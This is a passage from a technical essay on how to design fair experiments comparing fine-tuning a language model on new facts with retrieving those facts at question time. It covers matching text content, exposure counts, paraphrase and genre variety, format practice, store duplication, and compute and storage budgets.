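The first bracket is the effect of the route when both routes have the same text. The second is the effect of the expanded text on retrieval, which involves no change to the weights. If the generator has written out useful conclusions, R_E is higher than R_O, and the published comparison overstates how well training does relative to retrieval.

R_E can also fall below R_O. If the search returns five passages, five paraphrases of the sentence about Calder may take every place and leave out the sentence about Weyburn. The designer can prevent this by grouping each original passage with its expansions and returning one from each group, or by supplying the right passages without a search, which is cleaner for the storage question. In the invented experiment, the oracle evidence for a fact should contain everything about that fact that the weight route trained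 on. Running both routes on both texts adds arms, but the 200 facts support only one main comparison, which should be W_E against oracle evidence from the same text.

A second remedy is to have the tested model write its own expansions. Anything the 8-billion-parameter model adds then comes from knowledge and reasoning that the retrieving copy also has. The quality may suffer less than expected, since Abonizio and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B's paraphrases of the news articles worked as well for training as GPT-4o's. The retrieving model still has to make inferences while answering that the expansions already spell out for the trained model. A weaker generator may also make more mistakes, which the audit should count.

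The strictest remedy is to keep the tested conclusions out of both texts. The generator never sees the probes, and the designer deletes any passage that directly states the answer to a probe meant to require inference. A keyword filter would miss "visitors staying in Weyburn should first travel to Calder", so a second model has to judge each passage by its meaning. This remedy would be too strict for the system question, because writing out consequences in advance is one of the main ways a developer can improve the weight route. The designer should allow it there as long as the generator doesn't see the probes.

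Sometimes nobody has the resources to run the missing arms of a comparison. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, built a store of 32 million short problem-solving procedures from published reasoning traces. They tested whether the store still helps a model that had probably been trained on largely the same traces. They call this comparison "not fully controlled" because the exact training data and computation are unclear and the store covers only about a tenth of the original corpus.

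The results were mixed. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the store raised the score from 0.658 to 0.708, but the same number of attempts without the store reached 0.692 when only the shortest were kept. On difficult science questions, the score fell from 0.553 to 0.534. Wu and colleagues add that a controlled version would repeat the training from the underlying model, which was beyond their budget. Readers can therefore see what differed and which experiment would fix it. The paper's conclusion that fine-tuning is a strong way to learn from a corpus goes a little further than this, because the comparison doesn't include the model without that training.

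### Facts that the model doesn't already know

If the model already knows a fact, it doesn't need to learn it by either route. Designers can avoid prior knowledge by using invented facts or events later than the model's training data. They can instead choose facts that contradict what the model believes, which tests something somewhat different.

Invented facts give the most control, but strange names can disadvantage retrieval. Lampinen and colleagues replaced the names of their fictional celebrities with nonsense words, and the model that had the documents in its prompt did much worse. They suggest that training may make such words more familiar, which would help the weight route for a reason unrelated to belief. Ordinary-sounding names such as Calder are safer. The designer should also assign the ports to the ferries at random, so that the names give no clue to the answers.

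Recent events come with realistic text and real connections to older knowledge, but a model can predict some of the events from earlier news. The generator's training data may also include the events even when the tested model's doesn't.

Learning facts that contradict prior knowledge comes closest to a change of mind. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares putting retrieved passages in the prompt with encoding the same passages as parameters. When the passages conflicted with what the model already knew, encoding them made its answers follow them more faithfully. Combining the two methods worked best overall. But the encoding used question-answering exercises based on the passages, so part of the advantage may come from the exercises. Because the original model starts with an opposing belief about such facts, the designer should count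 old answers separately from other errors. Averaging results for these facts with results for invented facts would hide the effect of that opposing belief.

To check for prior knowledge, the designer compares the no-evidence arm's score with the score expected from guessing. The multi-hop comparison also used QASC, an older set of science questions with eight options each. Untouched models scored between 0.341 and 0.457 on it, well above the 0.125 expected from guessing, so they knew some of the material. On the 2024 events they scored between 0.276 and 0.326, much closer to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

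It is better to drop a fact only if the model answers several different questions about it correctly, because a model that doesn't know the fact still has a one in four chance of guessing the answer to a single four-option question. With five questions and independent guesses, this rule would wrongly drop about one in a thousand unknown facts (0.25⁵). Guesses about the same fact are rarely independent, so the real rate would be somewhat higher.

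The generator needs the same check, run without the documents in its prompt, and so does the search. When Wu and colleagues used ordinary Google results as a baseline, many of the pages directly contained the answers to the test problems. Limiting the search to pages from before the end of 2023 removed most of those pages.

### The same documents in the prompt or in training

Lampinen and colleagues tested three of the four conditions in the crossed design: original text in the prompt, original text in the weights, and expanded text in the weights. Besides the fictional celebrities, they used three sets of nonsense facts.

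The first had 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated with ten different openings. The test asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The second had 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", and the model had to rank the possible statements about troff and yomp. The third hid a real hierarchy of 110 kinds of animals and objects behind nonsense words and spread it over 2,200 short articles. Its tests ranged from rephrased facts, to reversals and syllogisms, to categories for which the training text gave only the parent category. The wrong options were true of other things in the data, so the model couldn't pick the right answer just because it sounded familiar.

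The untouched model scored near chance on the celebrities, the comparisons and the syllogisms, so it didn't know the answers beforehand. The model with the documents in its prompt then beat the trained model on average, but by very different margins:

- On the celebrities, where the gap was widest, the trained model's score was actually below chance, because each question had four options. It always preferred names that had appeared as answers in training, so training had taught it a misleading habit as well as failing to teach the reversal.
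- On the nonsense comparisons the prompt's advantage was smaller, perhaps because of the nonsense words.
- On the syllogisms the trained model did better than chance, probably by association, but the prompt did much better.
- On the hierarchy the prompt had a moderate advantage. Training alone produced some correct reversals there. If "birds include eagles" appears next to "eagles have wings", the second sentence also points to the link between eagles and birds. On categories with only a parent given, the prompt hardly helped.

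The researchers then used a model to expand the training text in two ways. With a local prompt, they asked it to rephrase each sentence and draw inferences from that sentence alone. With a global prompt, they showed it all the documents and asked for every consequence of one of them. Both methods improved the trained model, and the global prompt generally gave the best results on the hierarchy. On the syllogisms and in many of the hierarchy tests, the trained model now beat the untouched model with the original documents in its prompt.

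This last comparison is W_E against R_O. The local prompt gave reversals as examples of what to write, turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips", so the expanded training text could contain the statements that the test asked for. The comparison is good evidence that developers can make weights more useful by writing out consequences, but weak evidence that weights handle consequences better than a prompt does. An arm with the expanded text in the prompt would have helped to decide whether they do.

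Even before the expansion, the prompt and the training data didn't have quite equal content. For the largest data sets, the prompt held only one document in eight, because longer prompts confused the model, so it would usually have lacked a fact that appeared in a single document. The prompt led overall despite this disadvantage, which makes its lead more convincing. But the lead may depend on the model. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, putting documents in the prompt did worse than plain training on some tests, including syllogisms. The same could happen in the invented experiment, which also uses a small model, although newer models of that size may use a prompt better.

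### Facts that training leaves unused

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, examines why training on a fact so often fails to make its consequences available. The term comes from experiments on rats. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty ignores the food and water in a maze, but goes straight to them later when it needs them. The researchers argue that models, by contrast, mostly learn information in the form that the training task requires, and have trouble using it for a different task later.

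In their test, a model trains on "Plato taught Aristotle" and then answers "Who did Plato teach?" and "Who taught Aristotle?", each with and without the sentence in the prompt. They expect the model to fail only on "Who taught Aristotle?" without the sentence. Success in the other three conditions would show that it remembers the fact and knows how to reverse it. The same design works for the Orrin ferry, using the questions about Calder and about the tourist in Weyburn.

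One of their data sets used codebooks, which assign an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. The models trained on the full definition of each codebook and on messages encoded with it, but for some codebooks the training messages never used certain symbols. A trained model could recite the definitions, and it could encode those symbols when its prompt included the definition, but it scored close to zero otherwise. A model that also received the right document, among some irrelevant ones, solved most of these cases. Results on reversed relations were similar, with 200 of 20,000 reversals held out of training.

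Extra text alone is less likely to explain the gain, because irrelevant documents didn't substantially help and neither did training on more text at each step. Retrieval wasn't sufficient either, because models have to learn how to use a prompt. When the training data contained no examples of using information from earlier in the same document, the model with retrieval got only about 12% of the held-out reversals and 6% of the held-out codebook items right. Retrieval's advantage also depends on the facts, since the trained model did fairly well without retrieval on a version of the nonsense hierarchy with strong associations.

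The researchers trained these small models from scratch, and the retrieval arm had also trained on the documents. The experiment therefore compares trained weights with and without oracle retrieval, which leaves out the difficulty of finding the right document. Within that limit, the results give a plausible reason why W_O is so often low.

Lampinen and colleagues note that expanding the training text requires guessing which questions will come up later, while retrieval happens after the question is known. The weight route will therefore look better if the generator happens to write out the consequences that the probes test, and worse if it writes out others. The designer should report the share of probes whose answers appear in the training text, and score those probes separately from the rest.

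## Matching how often and in how many forms each fact is seen

Two routes that receive the same claims still process them a different number of times. An exposure is one occasion on which a system processes a statement of a fact, in training or in a prompt. If the weight route trains on 24 examples about the Orrin ferry, it has 24 exposures before the test and none during it. The retrieval route has none before the test, then one for every question on which the search returns the sentence about the ferry. Ten probes on each fact could produce ten exposures, but their effects don't accumulate, because the weights stay the same from one question to the next.

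The two kinds of exposure also work differently. A training exposure changes the weights slightly, and that change has to last until the test, whereas a sentence in the prompt is available while the model answers. A single copy in the prompt was enough for O'Neill and colleagues' unmodified model to reach its ceiling of 91%.

Even among methods that train the weights, the amount a model learns from one exposure varies. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) compares pretraining in 4-bit and 16-bit number formats. The 4-bit models needed about 1.3 times as many exposures to reach the same recall of synthetic facts, although the final validation loss differed by less than 1%. Models in both formats rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer. The amount of training per fact varies much more across published recipes. The models in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*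 saw each new fact about 11 times, while Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, trained adapters on users' personal facts for 1,500 steps per fact. A report that training did worse than retrieval therefore means little unless it gives the number of exposures per fact.

### Equal counts, plateaus and curves

A designer can set the counts equal, take each route to its own plateau, or measure whole curves.

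If each method sees the fact once, the trained model gets a single pass over one sentence, which will usually teach it very little. The result is useful to someone whose assistant is told about a move only once, but it doesn't show which method gives more coherent beliefs once the system has learned the fact properly. Raising both counts to 24 doesn't help, because 24 copies in a prompt are no more comparable to 24 training steps than one copy is to one step. Equal counts are most useful for comparing training runs with each other, where they separate the effect of varied wording from the effect of repetition.

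To find a plateau, the designer increases the exposures on each route until its score stops improving. For the weight route that means more passes and more wordings, and for retrieval it means more passages in the prompt. The designer can then compare the best score each route reaches with this text and this training recipe. This suits the storage question because neither score is held down by too few exposures.

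The designer has to look for the plateau in the model's answers, because the training loss can be misleading. In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to reproduce texts word for word, and some reached an average loss near zero while getting almost none of the tokens right. The low loss on many easy tokens had hidden the high loss on a few hard ones, and one wrong token can make everything after it wrong.

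The questions used to find the plateau also have to differ from the training text. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes models trained to name the right web page for a query. After 16 exposures to each pair of query and page, a model with 0.6 billion parameters ranked the right page first for 67.4% of the trained pairs, compared with 64.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model after two exposures. But extra repetition made the small model worse on queries it had never seen. Its score fell from 17.9% after two exposures to 14.5% after 16, little better than its starting score of 13.7%. A designer who tested only the trained pairs would have missed this decline and kept adding repetitions. In the invented experiment, a few dozen extra facts with their own probes can be used to find the plateau, which leaves the 200 facts untouched until the main test.

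To plot full curves, the designer trains with several exposure counts and several numbers of wordings, and compares every result with retrieval. Counts of 1, 4, 16 and 64 with 1, 4 or 16 wordings give nine possible combinations, since a fact can't appear in more wordings than it has exposures. The most useful conclusion from these curves is how much continual training it takes to overtake retrieval, or that training didn't overtake it within the range tested.

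*Synthetic Mixed Training* contains a curve of this kind for an 8-billion-parameter model learning a set of stories. When the model trained on only generated questions or only generated documents, its accuracy levelled off below the retrieval baseline. With an even mixture of the two, it matched retrieval at about 350 million training tokens and reached 67.0% at 700 million, a relative gain of 2.6% over retrieval, or less than two percentage points. By then the training text was more than 400 times as long as the stories. Retrieval would have come out ahead in a study that stopped at 100 million tokens, or in a plateau test that used only one kind of text.

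The paper estimates that a 14-billion-parameter model would need 102 times as many synthetic tokens as source tokens to match retrieval, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model 813 times as many. Both figures are extrapolated from a fitted line, since the models were trained on at most 88 million tokens, about 55 times the source. Larger models plausibly need less text, but the figure of 813 is little more than a guess.

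The 200 invented facts are enough for only one main comparison, which the designer should make at the plateau. The designer should treat the curve as exploratory evidence of how much the result depends on when training stopped.

### Twenty-four copies or twenty-four versions

The best evidence on how wording matters when each fact is seen equally often comes from O'Neill and colleagues. They wrote 247 invented facts, most of which contradict common knowledge, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". In one condition, the model trained repeatedly on the same statement of each fact in two fixed formats. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples per fact: rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in some scenario, and contrasts with the ordinary rule. Both conditions took 24 training steps per fact.

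The test questions required the model to recall the fact, recognise it in other words, apply it, combine it with other knowledge, or say how it departs from the usual case. One question was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, an answer was correct only if it concluded that the cold would melt the vessel. Under lenient grading, an answer also counted if it stated the melting rule without settling the question. Lenient accuracy minus strict accuracy therefore measures how often a model can recite a fact but fails to use it.

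The gap was 26 to 28 percentage points after repeated statements and 3 to 4 points after varied examples. This held for Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters trained with adapters, and for the 4-billion-parameter model with full fine-tuning. The gap nearly measures a lack of belief integration, but a designer shouldn't report it alone, because a model that has learned nothing also has a gap of zero.

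Training on the repeated statement for 192 steps instead of 24 didn't close the gap. Recall stayed high, but performance on the harder questions didn't consistently improve. Another possible explanation is that the varied examples gave the model extra information, because they contained worked-out consequences. O'Neill and colleagues checked this by training on 24 different prompts that only recalled or restated the fact. At 192 steps the gap was 5.4 points, compared with 27.4 for the repeated statement, so most of the benefit didn't depend on being shown consequences.

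The difference was even larger when they wrote twenty facts into the model one after another. At the end, strict accuracy on the first nineteen was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the accuracies were 2.9% and 36.8%. Distillation on the same varied prompts fell in between, at 13% when the teacher generated the answers in advance and 27% or 31% when the student generated its own.

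To find out whose wording mattered, they wrote one fact, followed it with ten others, and varied the training of each separately. They repeated this for 24 original facts. These are the strict accuracies on the original fact at the end:

| Training of the original fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts in varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
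| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varying the later facts added 37.6 points on average (95% interval 28.9 to 46.3). Varying the original fact changed the result by −2.4 points (−9.2 to 4.1). The second result is somewhat at odds with earlier research cited in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), in which facts seen in paraphrases outlasted facts seen in identical text, although the interval leaves room for a small benefit. The effect of the later facts means that facts trained in sequence can't serve as each other's controls. If half of the 200 facts got repeated statements and half got varied examples in the same run, each half would affect how well the model kept the other.

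A model that failed questions about a fact had not necessarily lost it. In the 54 cases where the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact, the sentence stating that fact kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model was trained on it. Of the wrong answers, 68.8% contained material from a later fact.

A result from Xu and colleagues helps explain how both can be true. When a model always outputs its most probable token, it is certain to output a token with a probability above 0.5, but below that it may output another instead. Suppose that training raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.001 to 0.9. If later training leaves 69% of that gain in log-probability, the answer's probability is only about 0.11, and a more recent fact can easily be more probable. By the working definition of belief as what a system is disposed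 to say and act on, the model no longer believes the fact, though a designer who scored log-probabilities would count it as mostly retained.

O'Neill and colleagues point out that they didn't control the size of the weight changes. Twenty-four steps on one sentence moved the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples, which may explain part of the forgetting. Accuracy on 100 unrelated test items also dropped after twenty writes with varied examples, from 81.0% to 62.3%.

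### When repetition starts to hurt

How long repetition keeps helping depends on the training set-up. For *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were not in the OLMo-2 models' training data, then continued the models' pretraining with these documents inserted into batches of general text. With the 7-billion-parameter model and batches of 64, repeating the exact text improved performance on inference questions until about 20 exposures, after which performance levelled off and then dropped sharply. When the researchers rotated the original with nine paraphrases, performance improved until about 40 exposures.

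The curve can therefore drop sharply at the end, and the last version of the model may be one of the worst. A designer looking for the plateau should save the model at regular intervals and pick the version that does best on the extra facts.

These counts don't carry over to other set-ups. The 1-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with paraphrases than without. Batch size, the number of text sequences in each weight update, also mattered. At a batch size of 256, exact repetition did almost as well as paraphrasing on the inference questions, probably because the extra general text in each batch also reduced overfitting. On facts that the documents stated outright, paraphrasing helped the larger models in small batches but hurt the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models at 256. The batch-size experiment used only six documents, so the exact batch size at which paraphrasing stops helping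 is uncertain.

Lee and colleagues use this pattern to explain why paraphrases helped in Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), which used batches of 96, but hurt in Chang and colleagues (2024), which used batches of 2,048. The explanation is plausible, though the two studies also differed in other ways. O'Neill and colleagues used a batch size of 1, where variety should help a lot if the pattern holds, so their 24 varied examples might help less with large batches.

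Rewording is also only one kind of variety. Lee and colleagues had a model turn each document into blog posts, textbook chapters and forum-style questions and answers, and trained on equal numbers of tokens in every condition. In a run that resumed the original pretraining with batches of 1,024, the shares of correct multiple-choice answers were:

| Training text | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
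| None (before training) | 0.343 | 0.413 |
| Original documents | 0.372 | 0.421 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 0.375 | 0.417 |
| Blogs, textbooks and forum answers only | 0.423 | 0.509 |

The new genres did best even though they contained the exact phrases under test less often than the originals did. Judging only by how often the training text states a fact, we would have expected the opposite. Some of the gain may come from inferences that the generator added, which the content audit should catch. For each fact, the designer should record the number of exposures, wordings and genres separately, because a single total doesn't distinguish repetition from variety in wording and genre.

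### Practice in the format of the test

A trained model may fail a question because it hasn't learned the fact, or because it hasn't learned to produce facts in reply to that kind of request. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* separates these causes with two-stage training. Most of its experiments use Pythia-410M, a small model, and invented countries with invented capitals.

In the first stage, one copy of the model trained on 1,000 facts in five forms, including a statement, a question and a command. Another copy trained on the same facts only as statements, with the same number of tokens. In the second stage, both copies trained identically on 1,000 new facts, all in the form "The capital of X is Y". Both then completed that sentence correctly for more than 99% of the 300 new facts tested. Neither copy had trained on list entries, but when the prompt was the list entry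 "- Capital of X:", the copy trained on five forms got 97.7% right and the statement-only copy got none right.

The statement-only copy still scored zero after four times as much training on the new facts, so the missing answers weren't due to too few exposures. The same copy scored 94.8% when the list entry ended in "is" instead of a colon, so it had learned the facts.

The researchers then skipped the first-stage practice and instead put a share of the new facts into the five forms during the second stage. These are the correct answers in two forms that the training never used:

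| New facts trained in the five forms | List entry | "The capital of X:" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 12.2% | 50.8% |
| 5% | 38.1% | 71.8% |
| 20% | 74.4% | 88.0% |
| 100% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

Except in the last row, the model had seen the tested facts only as statements. It had learned how to respond from practice on other facts. When 5% of the facts appeared as reworded statements instead of in the five forms, the model scored only 0.3% on list entries. This suggests that part of the apparent benefit of variety in O'Neill and colleagues' result may come from practice at answering questions, since their varied examples included questions and answers.

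Practice helped even when the answers were false. When the first stage paired each country with another country's capital, accuracy on list entries for the new, correctly trained facts rose from zero to 63.9%. With currencies instead of capitals, it rose to 90.0%.

If the weight route in the invented experiment trains on questions and answers that look like the probes, its contradiction rate may fall because the model has practised answering such questions, even if storing facts in weights has no advantage. The unrelated-training arm can't correct for this. Its model gets the same practice but hasn't learned any of the 200 facts, so the practice can't help it recall them and its score stays near the floor.

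A better remedy is to give both routes the same practice first. The designer trains the model on other invented facts in all the request forms, then starts both routes from that model. The weight route learns the 200 facts from documents, and the retrieval route gets the same documents in its store. The designer should also keep a few probe formats out of all training and report the results on those formats separately. Such practice seems to help larger models too. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, generated questions about unrelated medical records helped an 8-billion-parameter model learn more from documents about the stories.

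The effect may be much weaker in a model that has already seen many kinds of request. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3% on list entries after training on statements alone. The model in the invented experiment may also need little practice, and testing it on the extra facts is a way to find out that takes little effort.

### Copies and rewordings in the store

If the weight route trains on 24 versions of a fact, the retrieval store could also hold all 24. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extra versions help a model that reads them in its prompt, using 1,900 questions about fictional events. Without documents, the models answered at most 3% of the questions correctly. The researchers then gave them one to five documents, each sufficient on its own for GPT-4o to answer the question. The documents were exact copies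 of one text, paraphrases of it, or texts from different genres, such as a news report and a blog post.

Extra copies and paraphrases didn't significantly improve the answers of the four models tested, which had 1 to 12 billion parameters. Documents from different genres improved correctness by 17% to 47%. Ross and colleagues attribute this to genre itself, having also built a set of 252 questions whose documents never contained the answer's wording. Part of the improvement may have a simpler cause, since a small model that can't find the answer in a news report gets another chance with a blog post but not with a second copy of the report.

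Copies can do some harm too. In a 60-question test in *CUE-R* (2026), duplicating a passage changed the correctness of at most 6.7% of answers, but it shifted which passages the model relied on. The shift was larger when the duplicate came first or right after the original than when it came last. Near-copies can also crowd useful evidence out of the search results, as *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) describes in a system in industrial use.

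The designer should therefore remove exact copies from the store and, as with generated expansions, let the search return only one rewording of each passage. But the designer should keep texts from different genres. If continual training uses a textbook chapter and a forum answer about the Orrin ferry, the store should hold both and the prompt should have room for them.

Repetition matters more when passages disagree. Ross and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which repeating a claim word for word swayed models' choices between conflicting sources. If Maya's store holds five mentions of Boston and one of Denver, a wrong answer may reflect only the count. For facts that replace older ones, the designer should put equal numbers of old and new statements in the prompt, or vary the ratio on purpose and report it.

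## Matching compute, storage and tuning effort

Training does its computation in advance, while retrieval adds some to every question, so which method uses more compute depends on the number of questions. The designer has to state that number before calling a comparison fair.

### Counting the operations

Three rules of thumb are enough to estimate most of the computation. Reading or generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, training all the weights takes about 6, and training an adapter takes about 4.

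Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical post from 2025, derives the ratios from a single weight matrix with N rows and N columns. Running a token forwards through it takes N² multiplications, each with an addition, so 2 operations per weight. Training then works backwards from the error. It takes another N² steps to pass the error to earlier layers, and N² more to work out how each weight should change. An adapter leaves the original weights fixed, so this last part drops out, and training the two thin matrices adds a small cost:

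full training: 3N² steps; adapter of rank R: 2N² + 6NR steps

With N = 4,096 and R = 16, the adapter needs 67% of the steps. The rules leave out the computation for attention, which relates each token to earlier ones and can be significant in long prompts.

In the invented experiment, the weight route trains on 24 examples of each of the 200 facts, with 40 tokens per example, and makes five passes over them. That comes to 200 × 24 × 40 × 5 = 960,000 training tokens. A model of the same size first has to write the 192,000 tokens of examples. The retrieval route adds 1,500 tokens of passages to each question. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the costs are:

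| Item | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training all the weights | 960,000 | 4.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Training an adapter instead | 960,000 | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Generating the training text | 192,000 | 0.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Reading the passages for one question | 1,500 | 2.4 × 10¹³ |

Building and searching the index takes very little compute here. An embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters could process all 192,000 tokens in 2.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, about as many as reading the passages for ten questions requires. Embedding a 30-token question adds less than 0.2% to the compute needed to read the passages, and comparing its vector with 4,800 others adds far less.

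### Where the two costs meet

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* gives the number of uses at which a more expensive preparation pays for itself, if quality is equal and there is no upkeep:

break-even = extra one-off cost / saving per question

Ignoring the small cost of the index, this gives 4.9 × 10¹⁶ / 2.4 × 10¹³, or about 2,050 questions, which is roughly ten per fact. With an adapter it is about 1,400. The model's size cancels out if the same model does everything, so a designer can calculate the answer from token counts alone:

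break-even = (3 × training tokens + generated tokens) / added prompt tokens

Over the 2,000 probes in one round of the experiment, the retrieval arm uses nearly as much compute as the training arm. A paper that reported only training compute would make retrieval seem to need almost none, and one that reported only prompt lengths would do the same for training.

Giving both routes equal information may require the store to hold the 24 versions of each fact too. Both routes then need the generated text, so the compute used to generate it cancels out of the comparison, and the break-even point drops to 1,920 questions.

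The formula measures a saving only if the two routes perform equally well. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, set the same condition when comparing a small model that had extra training with a larger one that needs more compute to run. If the trained model in the invented experiment contradicts itself more often than the one using retrieval, 2,050 is only the point at which a worse system starts to use fewer resources.

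Zhao and Ren also separate the expected saving from the chance of saving anything. Suppose there is an 80% chance that users ask 500 questions and a 20% chance that they ask 13,000 (also invented numbers). The average is 3,000 questions, so training is expected to use fewer resources, even though there is an 80% chance that retrieval would have used fewer.

### What moves the break-even point

The figure of 2,050 depends on choices that papers often leave out. In this table, each row changes one thing in the invented experiment, which otherwise trains all the weights:

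| Change | Break-even (questions) |
|---|---|
| None | 2,050 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model writes the training text | 3,040 |
| The generator reads a 300-token prompt for each example | 3,010 |
| Passages total 500 tokens | 6,140 |
| Passages total 6,000 tokens | 510 |
| A 0.6-billion-parameter model first ranks 128 chunks of 200 tokens | 900 |
| A cache supplies half of the passage tokens | 4,100 |
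| A cache supplies nine tenths of them | 20,500 |
| Computation while a user waits costs ten times as much | 200 |

It is easy to leave the generator's prompts out of the compute count. With a separate call for each of the 4,800 examples, the generator reads 1.44 million tokens, far more than it writes. Asking for all 24 versions of a fact in one call would avoid most of this reading. In retrieval, ranking the candidate chunks can take more compute than reading the chosen passages, even with a small ranking model.

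Prompt caching saves the keys and values that a model computes for each token of a text, so it doesn't have to process the text again. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, notes that caching unchanging text breaks even the first time the system reuses the cache. But the saved keys and values for each token depend on all the text before it, so a cached passage may not work after different text. When Shepard assembled caches from separately processed pieces, accuracy on questions that connect two facts was 48.5 to 79.5 percentage points lower.

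Caching therefore helps most when every prompt starts with the same text. The 200 original statements total about 8,000 tokens, at 40 tokens each, so the designer could skip the search, put them all in every prompt, and cache them. Training would then take far longer to save as much compute as it used, because most of what it saves is attention to cached tokens, which takes less compute than processing those tokens from scratch.

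Frequent updates favor retrieval over training, because training saves compute only if the model answers enough questions before the facts change again. If 20 of the 200 facts change, training only on the new versions takes as much compute as processing the retrieved passages for about 205 questions. If the designer also repeats half the examples for the other 180 facts to keep the model from forgetting them, that rises to about 1,070 questions.

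Shepard measured this trade-off on a related kind of memory, a small key-value cache that training adjusts until the model answers as if it had the full text in its prompt. The model's own weights stay fixed. Starting from one patient's records, Shepard added another patient's at each of 13 updates and tested the result on 280 questions about all of them:

| Method | Cost of the last update, relative to retraining from scratch | Final accuracy |
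|---|---|---|
| Never updated | None | 35.0% |
| New records only | About 1/15 | 37.5% |
| New records and half the old training data | About 1/2 | 51.8% |
| New records and all the old training data | About 1.06 | 52.5% |
| Retrained from scratch | 1 | 46.4% |

The updates that used the least compute produced no measurable improvement. The experiment used one model and one random seed, and could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so the last two update methods may have beaten retraining from scratch by chance. The results are still a good reason not to estimate an update's compute from the new facts alone.

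The invented experiment's break-even point of 2,050 questions may also be too low. In Shepard's experiment, training 50 memories took about 600 times as much compute as answering the 14,000 test questions, so on average training each memory took as much as answering 168,000 questions. Shepard's experiment used much more training text than the invented one, with 6,200 to 8,100 synthetic conversations per patient. Shepard gives no break-even number because it depends on how often users ask questions.

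### Which budget to hold equal

Under equal write compute, both routes get the same computation before the first question. With the 4.9 × 10¹⁶ operations that training uses, the same model could read or write about 3 million tokens for the store, or over 15,000 per fact. The retrieval route could use this computation to work out what follows from each fact and save the conclusions.

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, tested this kind of preparation. They split maths problems into a background text and a question. Before seeing the question, a model drew inferences from the background and rewrote it in a form that might be more useful. It then answered the question from the rewritten text. With this preparation, the model needed about a fifth as much computation at question time to reach the same accuracy on both school-level and competition problems. More preparation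 raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school-level problems and 18% on the competition problems.

Preparing in advance also saved money overall when several questions shared a background. With ten questions per background, the average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower than with one. This assumes that a token generated at question time costs ten times as much as one generated in advance, because fast responses cost more to serve. If both cost the same, the saving would be smaller.

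The gains were larger when the question was easy to predict from the background. When the model could reason at length after seeing the question, it did slightly better with the original text on the school-level problems, perhaps because the rewritten version contained distracting material. The tests used maths problems, and models from 2024 and early 2025, so the gains may not be the same size for beliefs. But the results show that a retrieval arm with no preparation is a weak baseline when the weight route uses a lot of compute to generate text and train on it. The designer should also add any conclusions written for the store to the training text, so that both arms have the same information.

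The designer can give both routes the same amount of computation per question. The trained model has no passages to read, so it can be allowed to write up to 1,500 tokens of reasoning before it answers. This takes about as many operations as reading 1,500 tokens, but more time, because the model writes one token at a time. The designer can instead retrieve fewer passages, but retrieving none would remove the retrieval route from the comparison.

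Which method looks more efficient can depend on whether the comparison uses tokens or time. In *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, summarising the retrieved notes before answering cut the memory text in the prompt from 226 tokens to 44 on 180 questions about long conversations. But the median response time rose from 0.154 to 0.367 seconds because writing the summary took time. Every method scored below 5% on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, so the results are useful for comparing token use and response time but not answer quality.

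**Equal lifetime compute.** The designer states the number of questions and gives both routes the same total compute. For 500 questions, retrieval uses 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations to read passages, enough to generate the training text and train on it for about one pass. For 10,000 questions, the total allows about 25 passes. Repeating the text can lower performance on new questions, so the designer should let each route use less than its full budget.

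The designer runs retrieval memory and continual training at several resource budgets and plots each method's best score at each budget. If one method does better at every budget, readers don't need to know how many questions the system will get to choose between them. If the curves cross, the useful result is the budget where they cross. The designer should vary each method's settings together, because keeping one low can hide the benefit of raising another. In *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, raising the reading limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens improved F1 by 0.89 points when the store held an eighth of the conversation history, and by 3.82 points when it held all of it.

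For the storage question, the designer compares the routes at their plateaus and only needs to report the resources each one used. For the system question, the designer should compare them at equal total resource use over their lifetimes, with the number of queries fixed in advance, and label any frontier exploratory.

### Comparing bytes

Storage is easy to measure for a retrieval store but harder to interpret for weights. At 1,024 two-byte numbers per vector, the vectors for all 4,800 examples take about 10 MB, and their text adds less than 1 MB. Storing only the 200 original statements takes about 0.4 MB in total. A rank-16 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has about 44 million parameters, or 88 MB, based on the parameter counts that Thinking Machines gives. Training all the weights produces a new 16 GB copy of the model.

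The designer should also count the 1.2 GB embedding model if the device needs it only for the search. Caches can be large too, since the saved keys and values for 8,000 tokens take about 1 GB in a model laid out like Llama-3.1-8B.

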